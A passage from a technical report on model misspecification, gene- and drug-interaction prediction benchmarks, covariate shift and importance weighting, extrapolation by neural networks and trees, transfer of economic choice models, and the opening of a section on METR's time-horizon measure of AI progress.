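
Better measures can also make deep-learning models look worse. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that many perturbations shift cells in a common direction. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the same phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. A model can score well by learning only this shared shift and nothing specific to the perturbed gene. The researchers conclude that predicting unseen perturbations is harder than the usual scores suggest.

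Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that every measure has drawbacks. For instance, scoring only the most affected genes leaves out those that should be predicted not to change. They consider the ability to find truly non-additive effects an interpretable and relevant measure, and the deep-learning models had failed on it.

In larger benchmarks from 2026, the ranking of models depended on the measure. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. Additive and linear baselines often predicted the effects of perturbing pairs of genes better than complex models did when the training data included one or both genes. But PerturbNet, a deep-learning model that predicts a whole population of cells instead of an average, was best at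 identifying which genes would change.

In *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, Gao (2026) tested eight methods on two collections of gene pairs and found no neural network that consistently beat the additive rule. The table shows some results from the leukaemia-cell experiment. CPA, scGPT and GEARS are deep-learning models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also tested.

| Method | Average error, all genes | Average error, 20 most affected genes | Wins against the additive rule |
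|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 0.0142 | 0.212 | – |
| Ridge regression | 0.0118 | 0.231 | 60 of 75 |
| CPA | 0.0175 | 0.340 | 11 of 75 |
| scGPT | 0.0224 | 0.630 | 6 of 75 |
| GEARS | 0.0336 | 0.289 | 0 of 75 |

The wins are based on errors across all genes. Ridge regression beats the additive rule on that measure but not on the 20 most affected genes, probably because the additive rule keeps the measurement noise in both single effects, while the ridge penalty shrinks it. Shrinking the noise helps most with the many genes that barely respond. In the second collection, CPA beat the additive rule on 29 of 44 pairs, although CPA's average error was slightly higher.

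A fairly simple neural network published in November 2026 did beat the rule. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, trained it on 105 single-gene perturbations, covering 47,269 cells, and tested it on 111 pairs. They used 20 other pairs to decide when to stop training but fitted no parameters to any pair. To predict a pair, the network applies one gene's effect, then calculates the other gene's effect on the altered cell, so the effect of one gene can depend on the other. It does this in both orders and averages the results.

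OCCAM had lower expression errors than the additive rule and predicted the pattern of change better. It improved on the rule for both the 36 pairs with the most nearly additive effects and the 36 with the least additive effects. Some of the gain in both groups could come from reducing noise, so this result does not show how much OCCAM learned about interactions. OCCAM also had information that the additive rule lacks, including networks of known gene relations, text about each gene and protein sequences. The 2025 finding still holds for the models it covered, but a neural network has now beaten the additive rule on these data.

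### Why the additive rule is hard to beat

If a network can represent the additive rule, the best rule it can represent is at least as good. Any error beyond the additive rule's must then come from estimation or optimisation, not from the functional form. The gene-pair data make estimation difficult. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' design, the 62 training pairs were about 1.3% of the pairs that 100 genes can form, and none was a test pair. The model therefore has to infer a test pair's interaction from other pairs or from outside knowledge. This is harder than filling the table of averages for ten binary features, where more data eventually reaches every cell.

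Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, measured how well a neural network does this on the same experiment. For the median pair, the measured interaction was 46% as large as the total response, or 21% of its squared size. The additive rule therefore captures most of the response, and a model can improve on it only if it predicts part of the interaction without adding as much error of its own.

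The network had a lower average error than the additive rule only when its training data included both genes in other pairs. Its error was on average 8% smaller for those 113 pairs and 5% larger for the other 18. For the 113 pairs, it recovered about two thirds of the true interaction but also predicted unrelated deviations about 0.8 times as large as the true interaction. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. During training, the errors in the predicted interactions began to grow after about 30,000 steps, while the overall error kept falling until about 50,000. Stopping when the overall error was lowest therefore selected a network that was already getting worse at predicting interactions.

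Poorly chosen assumptions also added error. Gao found that the further a GEARS prediction was from the additive one, the larger its error tended to be (rank correlation 0.98). Removing the model's graph, which links genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together, cut the error by about a third, although the model still did worse than the additive rule.

It is less clear how much of the remaining fifth is noise. Gao argues that weak interactions cannot explain the failures, because measured interactions amounted to 68% of the total effect in this experiment and followed patterns shared by many pairs. But noise could contribute to both findings. A measured interaction is calculated from the averages for the pair, for each gene alone and for the control cells. If the control average is precise and each of the other averages has noise variance v, the interaction has noise variance 3v, compared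 with v for the pair's own effect. Noise could also produce shared patterns, because an error in the measured effect of gene A enters the calculated interaction for every pair that includes A.

*BEND 2.0* (2026) tested predictions of how DNA mutations affect splicing, a step in processing a gene's message. The predictions of one large model, NTv3, had a correlation of 0.500 with the measured effects of double mutations, but only 0.046 with the interactions between the two mutations. Replacing its predicted interactions with zero lowered the first correlation only to 0.493. Repeated measurements of the interactions correlated at 0.171, so even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only about √0.171 = 0.41 with a single measurement. Noise is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the model still fell well short of that limit.

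*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that the additive rule benefits from an assumption that is nearly right for many gene pairs. This fits the evidence, but the rule's success does not show that genes act independently. The older deep-learning models predicted less accurately than the additive rule mainly because their estimation and optimisation errors were larger than its approximation error. OCCAM reduced those errors with a better procedure and more outside information.

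### Predicting how lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict life outcomes from survey data. The survey followed 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000, and the data included 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The six outcomes, measured at age 15, included the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether it had faced eviction. Participants received the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers kept the rest for evaluation.

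The 160 teams used many different methods, but none predicted accurately. The best submissions explained about 20% of the variance in grades and material hardship on held-out families, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. The organisers also fitted a linear or logistic regression with only four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a similar measure at age nine. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse. Even this small lead is slightly overstated, because the organisers chose the best of the 160 submissions using the same held-out families on which they reported its accuracy.

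The flexible models in this comparison differed from the simple ones in their inputs as well as their functional form. They had thousands of extra variables and still predicted only slightly better, so the result is evidence about those variables as well as about the curves and interactions that the simple models left out. Salganik and colleagues note that it applies to particular outcomes, variables and families, and that predictability may differ elsewhere.

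One explanation is that most of the variation is noise given these inputs. Some of it may come from chance events that nobody could predict from a survey at age nine. Garip, in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, adds that the surveys may have missed something essential about some families. Better questions would reduce the error from missing information but not the error from chance events. The outcomes were also self-reported, so inaccurate answers may account for some of the error.

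Garip also suggests that the dataset was too small for machine learning to show its strengths. Suppose an outcome has variance 1, the noise variance is 0.8, and interactions missing from a simple model account for 0.02. Under the crossing formula from earlier in the report, a flexible model then needs 0.8/0.02 = 40 families per extra coefficient to match the simple model's predictions, so 2,121 training families could support about 53 extra coefficients. The 12,942 variables form about 84 million pairs. Unless the analyst already has a good idea which pairs matter, even useful interactions could be impossible to learn from this sample.

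The predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the error depended much more on the family than on the method. Garip suggests that this second pattern may point to missing information about certain families. However, weak predictions produce the pattern almost automatically. If 6% of families face eviction and every model gives each family a risk of about 6%, the squared error is about 0.88 for each family that faces eviction and 0.004 for every other family, regardless of the method. Salganik and colleagues did find that errors were large where the event occurred and small elsewhere.

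Agreement among the teams does not rule out estimation error, because they all learned from the same families. Completeness is also hard to measure here, since with so many variables there are no large groups of families with identical answers. It would be more practical to fit the same methods to growing shares of the training families. If held-out error were still falling at the full sample size, more families would help, but if it had levelled off, better variables would be more promising. The published results make noise the most plausible main cause of the low accuracy, but they do not show how much a larger sample could have improved it.

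### Clinical risk models

Medical researchers usually predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or a complication, from tables of patient records. In 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for this purpose. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the review's 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias showed no benefit from machine learning.

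The review compared the methods only by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients but not whether its predicted risks are accurate. If a model predicted twice every patient's true risk, its AUC would still be the best possible, but a doctor using it might treat many patients unnecessarily. Of the 71 studies in the review, 56 did not report whether the predicted risks matched the observed frequencies. Two methods with the same AUC could therefore differ in the accuracy of their predicted risks, and either could be the more accurate.

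The labels "logistic regression" and "machine learning" also do not correspond neatly to "misspecified" and "flexible". Basic logistic regression assumes that the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, but an analyst can add splines and products of features to model curves and interactions. Under the definition that Hu and colleagues take from the 2019 review, logistic regression counts as statistical if experts fix its structure in advance, but may count as machine learning if the analyst uses the data to select the predictors or tune the penalty. Similar performance between the two categories is therefore weak evidence that a plain weighted sum is correct.

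Hu and colleagues list several properties of clinical data that favour the simpler method: small or moderate samples, noisy records, few predictors and relations that are often close to linear. Yes-or-no outcomes are especially noisy for an individual patient. Suppose a patient's true risk is 12% and a misspecified model predicts 10%. The squared error from the wrong risk is 0.02² = 0.0004, while the noise variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. If errors of that size were typical, the richer model would need about 264 patients per extra parameter to predict better, according to the crossing formula.

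A 2024 study by Silvey and Liu, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events (patients who have the outcome) per candidate predictor as logistic regression. If logistic regression needed 10 events per predictor, a model with 20 predictors would need 200 events, or 4,000 patients when 5% have the outcome. A random forest that needed 20 times as many would require 80,000 patients. A 2023 review found that even among logistic regression models for yes-or-no outcomes, 73% had samples below the recommended minimum.

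Flexible methods can gain more when the sample is large, the data contain strong curves or interactions, many predictors are informative and there is little noise. Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is clearly better with images and text, and they recommend choosing the method to suit the dataset. Their main proposal is to improve data quality, which is reasonable where noise dominates but would help less where a model omits a strong interaction between features that hospitals already record accurately.

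The clinical ties probably arise because well-prepared logistic models have a small approximation error and flexible models have a larger estimation error. The review did not establish this directly, since it did not analyze how sample size, the number of predictors or tuning affected the results. Training both kinds of model on the same patients, in samples of increasing size, would show whether the flexible models eventually predicted better.

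### A case where learning interactions paid off

A flexible model can beat a linear one just by fitting curved relationships, so a better score alone does not show that interactions mattered. In the earlier comparison on loan losses, boosted trees beat linear regression, but the comparison did not separate the effects of curves and interactions. Gijsen and colleagues' study of drug combinations gives clearer evidence because it measured errors in the interactions themselves.

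The data came from an experiment on how pairs of drugs affect the growth of yeast. For each pair, a grid combined eight doses of one drug with eight doses of the other, and each combination produced a growth curve with 96 measurements over 24 hours. The 200 grids produced 12,800 curves. Gijsen and colleagues held out two-by-two blocks of doses, trained a neural network on 11,577 curves and tested it on 464.

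They compared the network with the Bliss rule, a standard assumption that two drugs act independently. If the drugs alone prevent shares E₁ and E₂ of normal growth, the rule predicts that together they prevent

E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂.

For example, if two drugs prevent 50% and 40% of growth on their own, they should prevent 70% together. The rule multiplies the shares of growth that remain (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it is additive in the logarithms of those shares. Although the formula contains a product, it is not an interaction model in the relevant sense, because it allows each drug a separate effect at each dose but no departure from independence.

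The network's error in predicting departures from the Bliss rule was 0.22, on a scale where predicting no departure gives an error of 1. It therefore removed about 95% of the squared error that results from ignoring the departures. The rule uses the measured effects of each drug alone, which were also in the network's training data, so the network's advantage did not come from extra kinds of measurement. However, the Bliss rule is not a fitted linear model. An additive model fitted to all 11,577 curves could have captured part of the interactions, so the network's advantage over the best such model might be smaller.

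The same study shows why the network did well on drugs and poorly on genes. The table gives error relative to a rule with no interactions, which is the Bliss rule for drugs and the additive rule for genes.

| Held-out combinations | Related combinations in the training data | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses, two-by-two blocks | Nearby doses of the same two drugs | 0.22 |
| Drug doses, three-by-three blocks | Other doses of the same two drugs, further away | 0.30 |
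| Gene pairs | Other pairs containing each gene | 0.92 |
| Gene pairs | No other pair for at least one gene | 1.05 |

The difference comes mainly from what the training data covered. The network was trained on about 58 of the 64 dose combinations in each drug grid, and the effect changes smoothly with dose, so it could estimate a missing combination from its neighbours. For a new gene pair, the training data included no measurements of the two genes together. The size of the interactions does not explain the difference, because they made up only about 5% of the squared response in the typical drug experiment, compared with 21% for the gene pairs. The choice of model mattered much less, since an ordinary regression model recovered the drug interactions almost equally well.

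## What happens when the inputs change

Held-out error measures how well a model predicts cases like those in its training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a bank starts lending to younger customers or a hospital applies a risk model to patients from another region. A correctly specified model then loses some precision, but a misspecified one can become useless because its fit is only the best approximation for the old inputs.

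### One relation, two sets of inputs

The best linear rule minimizes the average squared gap between the line and the curve, so it fits most closely where inputs are common. The same curve can therefore produce different fitted lines where inputs differ, as in the cold and hot towns. Berk and colleagues warn that trials of the same education subsidy in two places can disagree for this reason alone if the places differ in average education.

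The earlier target x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ shows how large the damage can be. When the features were independent, the best linear rule was x₁ + x₂. Suppose instead that they agree in 95% of training cases, with +1 and −1 still equally common for each. The product x₁x₂ then averages 0.9, so the best linear rule replaces 2x₁x₂ with the constant 1.8 and becomes 1.8 + x₁ + x₂. Suppose also that the features disagree in 95% of cases when the rule is used.

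| x₁ | x₂ | Regression function | Fitted rule | Squared error | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.04 | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 1.8 | 14.44 | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 1.8 | 14.44 | 2.5% | 47.5% |

In training, the rule's squared error beyond noise is 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 14.44 = 0.76, and the rule explains 83% of the variance of the regression function. In use, the error rises to 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 14.44 = 13.72, although the true relation has not changed. Predicting the new average of −1.8 for every case would give an error of 0.96.

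Held-out data from the old mix would not reveal this problem, because the rule's error there is also 0.76. The analyst could still anticipate it before observing any new outcomes, because the new inputs show that the features now usually disagree.

If no combination of inputs is more than W times as common in use as in training, the error beyond noise can grow by at most a factor of W. In this example, W is 19 and the error grew 18-fold. A model with an error of 0.01 in training would have had an error of at most 0.19 in use, so reducing approximation error before this kind of shift also limits the error after it.

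### Weighting the training cases

The standard correction is importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed for misspecified models in 2000. It gives each training case the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how often the input x occurs in training and q(x) is how often it occurs in use. The weighted average of the squared errors in training then estimates the average squared error in use. The method needs inputs from the new cases but not their outcomes.

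In the example, cases whose features differ get a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the others get 1/19. Weighted least squares converges to −1.8 + x₁ + x₂. Its error is 0.76 in use but would be 13.72 on the old mix. The model is as misspecified as before, and weighting has only moved its large errors to cases that are now rare.

This correction gives much of the data almost no influence. Among 1,000 training cases, only about 50 have features that disagree, and those 50 carry 95% of the weight. A common measure of the lost information is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is about 55 here. This means a weighted average of the noise in all 1,000 cases varies about as much as a plain average over 55.

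A compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1.

| Power λ | Error in use with unlimited data | Effective size of 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 13.72 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 190 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 0.76 | 55 |

Full weighting is clearly worthwhile here because the missing interaction is large. If its coefficient were 0.1 instead of 2, and the noise variance were 1, full weighting would need more than about 500 observations to predict better than no weighting.

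The best power depends on quantities the analyst does not know, including the size of the misspecification. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) therefore fits the model with several powers and averages the results, using weights chosen from the data. The paper tests this on US birth records, using linear models fitted to 2016 births to predict birth weights in 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded the lowest error in the same trial, averaged over 1,000 trials.

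| Training births | No weighting | Full weighting | Average over powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The units are thousandths of a squared kilogram. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, though by very little with 200 births. This is evidence against weighting automatically when samples are small, but weaker evidence against it when they are large, because the variance that weighting adds would matter less. The relation between mothers' characteristics and birth weight may also have changed over the eight years, and weighting does not correct for that.

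The analyst also has to estimate the weights, usually by comparing the old and new inputs. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, warn that errors in the estimated weights bias the fitted coefficients, and that this bias can shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error as the sample grows. They instead predict the missing outcomes of the new cases with a flexible estimate of the regression function, and use the weights only to correct that estimate's errors. The coefficients converge to the right values if either the weights or the flexible estimate does. But an analyst with a good flexible estimate could use it to predict directly, so the method mainly helps those who need a simple formula.

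### When weighting is unnecessary

If the model is correctly specified, the same rule is best for every mix of inputs, so weighting has no bias to remove and usually adds variance. Suppose the outcome were x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and the features again shifted from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing. A linear model fitted to 1,000 cases from before the shift would have an estimation error after the shift of about 0.020 without weights and 0.037 with them.

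*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, which for normal noise of constant variance means ordinary least squares. With a large enough sample and under some regularity conditions, no method can reduce the worst-case error on the new inputs by more than a constant factor compared with plain maximum likelihood, even if the method uses those inputs in training. Shimodaira had shown only that plain maximum likelihood was the best of the weighted versions as the sample grew without limit.

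For linear regression with noise variance σ², the error in use is approximately

σ² · tr(Σ_use Σ_train⁻¹)/n,

where the two matrices hold the average products of the features with one another in use and in training, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of coefficients, so this becomes the familiar pσ²/n. A shift increases the error if the new cases vary in directions that the training data hardly covered.

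Adding the product x₁x₂ to the misspecified model makes it correct, with four coefficients. With 1,000 training cases, its error in use is then about 0.038, compared with 0.004 if the inputs had not changed. The error is higher after the shift because the predictions that now matter most depend on about 50 training cases. But 0.038 is still a twentieth of the 0.76 that the weighted linear model would have even with unlimited data. Weighting makes no difference to the four-coefficient model because it reproduces the average outcome for each combination of features.

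The theorem does not apply when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues prove that weighted maximum likelihood is then optimal in certain worst cases, provided the weights are bounded. They suggest that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct, which would make the unweighted result widely relevant. That is plausible for inputs the training data cover well. However, the theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters and a sample size above a threshold that depends on that number, so it does not directly cover a network with more parameters than observations.

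### Flexible learners under covariate shift

A nonparametric learner that can represent the regression function converges to it without weights wherever training data occur. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that unweighted nearest-neighbour classification converges as fast as any method can in such cases. The unweighted fit is not always the fastest, though. Ge and colleagues cite work on kernel ridge regression, a penalized method that predicts from similarities to the training cases. If the weights vary moderately but have no upper limit, a version with capped weights reaches the optimal rate.

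Nonparametric learners can also be misspecified. For instance, a method that produces only smooth curves cannot exactly represent a benefit that stops abruptly at an income threshold. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that when the model is misspecified, kernel ridge regression converges to the best rule in its class for the mix of inputs implied by the weights on the training examples. Without weights, this is the mix in the training data. Shimodaira's conclusion therefore extends from linear models to flexible ones, although the harm is smaller if the class comes close to the regression function.

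With enough data, the error from some misspecification of this type disappears. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression. They consider a true function that is too rough to belong to the model class but that rules in the class can approximate as closely as desired. They prove that the weighted error then falls to zero at a rate that depends on the roughness of the function and the severity of the shift, and they also give rates for capped weights. More data does not remove the error of a linear model that omits an interaction, because no linear rule comes arbitrarily close to the truth.

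Evidence on neural networks is mixed. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. This is probably because weights matter when a model must accept errors on some cases to reduce errors on others, and a network that fits every training case no longer has to. The network may still predict poorly in regions that become common, because many different rules can fit the training cases perfectly.

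### Predictions beyond the data

Importance weighting fails when the new inputs never occurred in training, because no weight can make up for missing cases. The limit on how much the error can grow also disappears, because W becomes infinite. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, point out that even without any shift, new cases can be more extreme than every case in a finite training sample. With 1,000 training cases and 20 independent continuous features, about 4% of new cases fall outside the training range on at least one feature.

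Beyond the range of its training data, a flexible learner continues the curve in a way that depends on how it is built. Suppose the town's records cover temperatures from 0 °C to 30 °C, and the analyst needs forecasts for hotter days. The two flexible fits in the table are idealized to follow the demand curve almost perfectly up to 30 °C.

| Predicted demand (megawatts) | 35 °C | 40 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
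| True curve | 52.5 | 70 | 120 |
| Quadratic | 52.5 | 70 | 120 |
| Neural network continuing in a straight line | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Tree or random forest | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Straight line fitted to all the data | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The tree puts every day hotter than its last threshold in the same leaf, so it predicts the average demand on the hottest days in its training data. A random forest averages many such trees, so its predictions are flat there too. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) calls this an important limitation of tree-based forecasting. One remedy is to fit a line within each leaf. Another is to use trees to set the parameters of a separate forecasting formula, whose output can go beyond the range of past outcomes.

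Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, produce functions made of linear pieces, which must eventually become straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens quickly. They trained networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, moving outward from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to one over the distance. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds an exception close to the origin, where such a network can extrapolate quadratically.

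More data from the same range does not change this. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), additional examples improve the placement of the linear pieces inside the range, but with no examples outside it, the network does not learn new bends there. The network extends its last piece, and its output does not indicate that the data no longer support the prediction.

Even when the true relation is linear, a neural network extrapolates it reliably only if the training data vary in enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data that extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted some features to one sign or held one constant, errors outside the training range became much larger. They connect this to misleading correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, the network has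 no examples that separate the animal from the background.

Networks can extrapolate curved relations if the right kind of curve is built in. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, two-layer networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking quadratic units produces higher powers. They also studied networks that operate on graphs. The shortest distance to a place is found by adding each neighbour's shortest distance to the length of the road from that neighbour, then taking the smallest sum. A network with the minimum step built in has to learn only the addition, which is linear, and can work on larger graphs than those used in training. A network without that step may fit the training graphs equally well but fail on larger ones.

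### Why the data cannot choose the continuation

Two formulas can agree almost exactly over the training range and separate beyond it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, quantify how hard it is to tell them apart. Let ε be the typical gap between two candidate curves within the range, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of observations. Whatever test the analyst uses, its chance of picking the right curve, under whichever curve it handles worse, is at most

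Φ(√n · ε/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is 100 times the gap, 1,000 observations allow at most a 56% chance, barely better than guessing. Reaching 95% would take about 108,000 observations. Cross-validation is subject to the same limit because its held-out cases come from the same range.

A few observations from just outside the range can be far more informative. Where the curves differ by the standard deviation of the noise, 11 observations are enough for a 95% chance of telling them apart. For the town, records from a single heat wave could be more useful than years of records from mild days.

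The researchers then tested how the choice of features affects extrapolation. They trained identical networks on noise-free values of sin(x) between −π and π, where a ninth-degree polynomial is almost indistinguishable from the sine curve. One network received x as input, and the other received sin(x) and cos(x). Both had an average error of 0.3% within this range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error rose to 155.9%, while the second's stayed at 0.3%. The second network succeeded because every new x produced a pair of feature values already covered in training. If the polynomial had been the true relation, the same features would have produced an error of about 100%.

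TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, also needed the right features. Its error was 226.2% when given x and 0.1% when given the periodic features. In a second experiment, the true relation was x², the training inputs ran from 1 to 2 and the test inputs from 2 to 10. Least squares on the logarithms of both variables had an error of 3.2%, because a power law becomes a straight line on that scale. TabPFN received the same logarithms but had an error of 85.4%, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outcomes. Good features therefore have to be paired with a model that extrapolates correctly from them.

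Buriticá and Engelke assume less than a complete formula. They transform the input and the outcome to a common scale and assume that the relation on that scale becomes nearly linear at the edge of the data. They predict with a random forest inside the range of the data and switch to the linear relation near its boundary. They show that the assumption holds for a wide class of models, and they prove that the relative error of the approximation vanishes as the boundary moves outward, provided that the new cases do not lie too far beyond it. This guarantee depends on the assumption being true where there is no data.

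The quadratic's perfect score in the table above has the same weakness. The quadratic is correct because the example defines demand by that formula. In a real town, demand would rise less steeply once every air conditioner was running at full power, and records from milder days would not show at what temperature that happens.

### Transferring models of risky choice

Economists have long argued that theories carry over to new settings better than flexible algorithms do. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this, again by predicting certainty equivalents, for lotteries with two possible prizes. The data came from 44 subject pools in 14 papers, an average of about 2,750 valuations per pool.

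The researchers first trained and tested each method within the same pool. A random forest and a kernel regression both predicted better than expected utility theory and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 pools. The advantage was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility theory.

They then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, for every pair of pools. Because some pools are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the test pool. Across pairs, the middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often transferred well, but its worst failures were much larger. When they compared the two directly, the forest's error was sometimes far above prospect theory's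 and rarely far below it.

A subset of the data suggests that the forest's disadvantage came from changes in the lotteries rather than from peculiarities of the people in its training pool. One paper had collected valuations in 30 countries, using the same 27 lotteries in 29 of them and 23 of those lotteries in the other. When the researchers transferred models between these countries, the methods had indistinguishable ranges of error. People in different countries could still value the same lottery differently, but this hurt every method about equally.

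Andrews and colleagues illustrate the reason with a single observation: people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree fitted to this observation predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory can also fit it exactly, with a suitable degree of risk aversion. People value a second lottery, which pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, at $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize, while the theory predicts just under $11. The theory does better because it already includes a rule for relating one lottery to another, which the tree would have to learn from examples.

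The kernel regression in this study has a similar problem. Its prediction is a sum of terms that each shrink to zero with distance from a training case, so the prediction approaches zero for a lottery unlike any in the training data. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the researchers set up the task. If the algorithms had predicted where each valuation fell between the two prizes, instead of a dollar amount, no prediction could have fallen below a lottery's smaller prize. The study did not test this.

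Other features of the design limit the conclusion. The algorithms used default settings, although tuning them within the training pool made transfer worse. Training on three pools instead of one reduced the gap, probably because three pools covered more kinds of lottery. The study included no pretrained models and no hybrids, such as the boosted trees that used a psychological theory's prediction as a feature. The study is good evidence that a model can predict slightly better than another on held-out data but much worse on new inputs. It is weaker evidence that economic theories in general transfer better than machine learning.

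### When the relation changes too

A model trained on a larger dataset may not transfer better if that dataset records different behaviour. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared a laboratory dataset of choices between gambles, covering 150 problems, with an online dataset from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, covering more than 13,000. Each model predicted the share of choices that went to one of two gambles. The table gives squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems held out from each dataset.

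| Model | Training data | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Neural network | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Random forest | Online | 1.44 | 1.03 |

Every model did better on the kind of data it was trained on. The laboratory data were too few to train a network alone, so the laboratory network had also learned from synthetic choices generated by BEAST, the psychological theory described earlier. The forests transferred better than the networks in both directions. The networks received only the basic description of each gamble, while the forests also received simple calculated features, such as the difference between the gambles' average payoffs, and features drawn from psychological research, such as whether one gamble was better at every level of payoff. Because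 the two methods had different inputs, the type of method is a poor guide to how well a model will transfer.

Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to the participants. When one gamble was better at every level of payoff, the share of choices going to it was usually 84% to 100% in the laboratory and 62% to 97% online. They modelled this by assuming that 28% of online participants guessed and the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory. They estimated that a gamble chosen by 95% of laboratory participants would get about 76% of online choices. This adjustment lowered the laboratory network's error on the held-out online problems from 2.77 to 1.53, but raised its error on laboratory problems from 0.53 to 1.43.

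This is a change in the relation between gambles and choices, so importance weighting would not correct it, and a model with the right form for the laboratory would still be wrong online. But the two datasets share few problems, so the researchers had to compare the networks' predictions instead of people's choices on identical gambles, and some of the remaining gap could come from the different problems. Giving both groups the same gambles would separate the two causes, as the 27 shared lotteries did for the 30 countries.

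## Forecasting AI progress with an assumed curve

Forecasters of AI progress fit a curve to past models and extend it into years with no data, so their predictions depend heavily on the form they assume. The best-known curve comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it, and that the length of tasks AIs can complete grows exponentially over time. The data test the assumption about difficulty fairly well because they cover tasks from seconds to many hours long, but they are a much weaker test of whether growth will stay exponential.

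### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same software tasks to professional engineers and to AIs. A task's human time is the average time taken by the engineers who succeeded, or an expert's estimate where METR has no valid measurement. Each AI attempts each task several times. An AI's 50% time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes in half of its attempts, regardless of how long the AI takes.

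To estimate the horizon, METR fits a logistic regression for each AI:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects the AI's ability and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. For GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, and a 36% chance of success on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon. The formula makes every doubling equally hard, whether from 2 to 4 minutes or from 2 to 4 hours.

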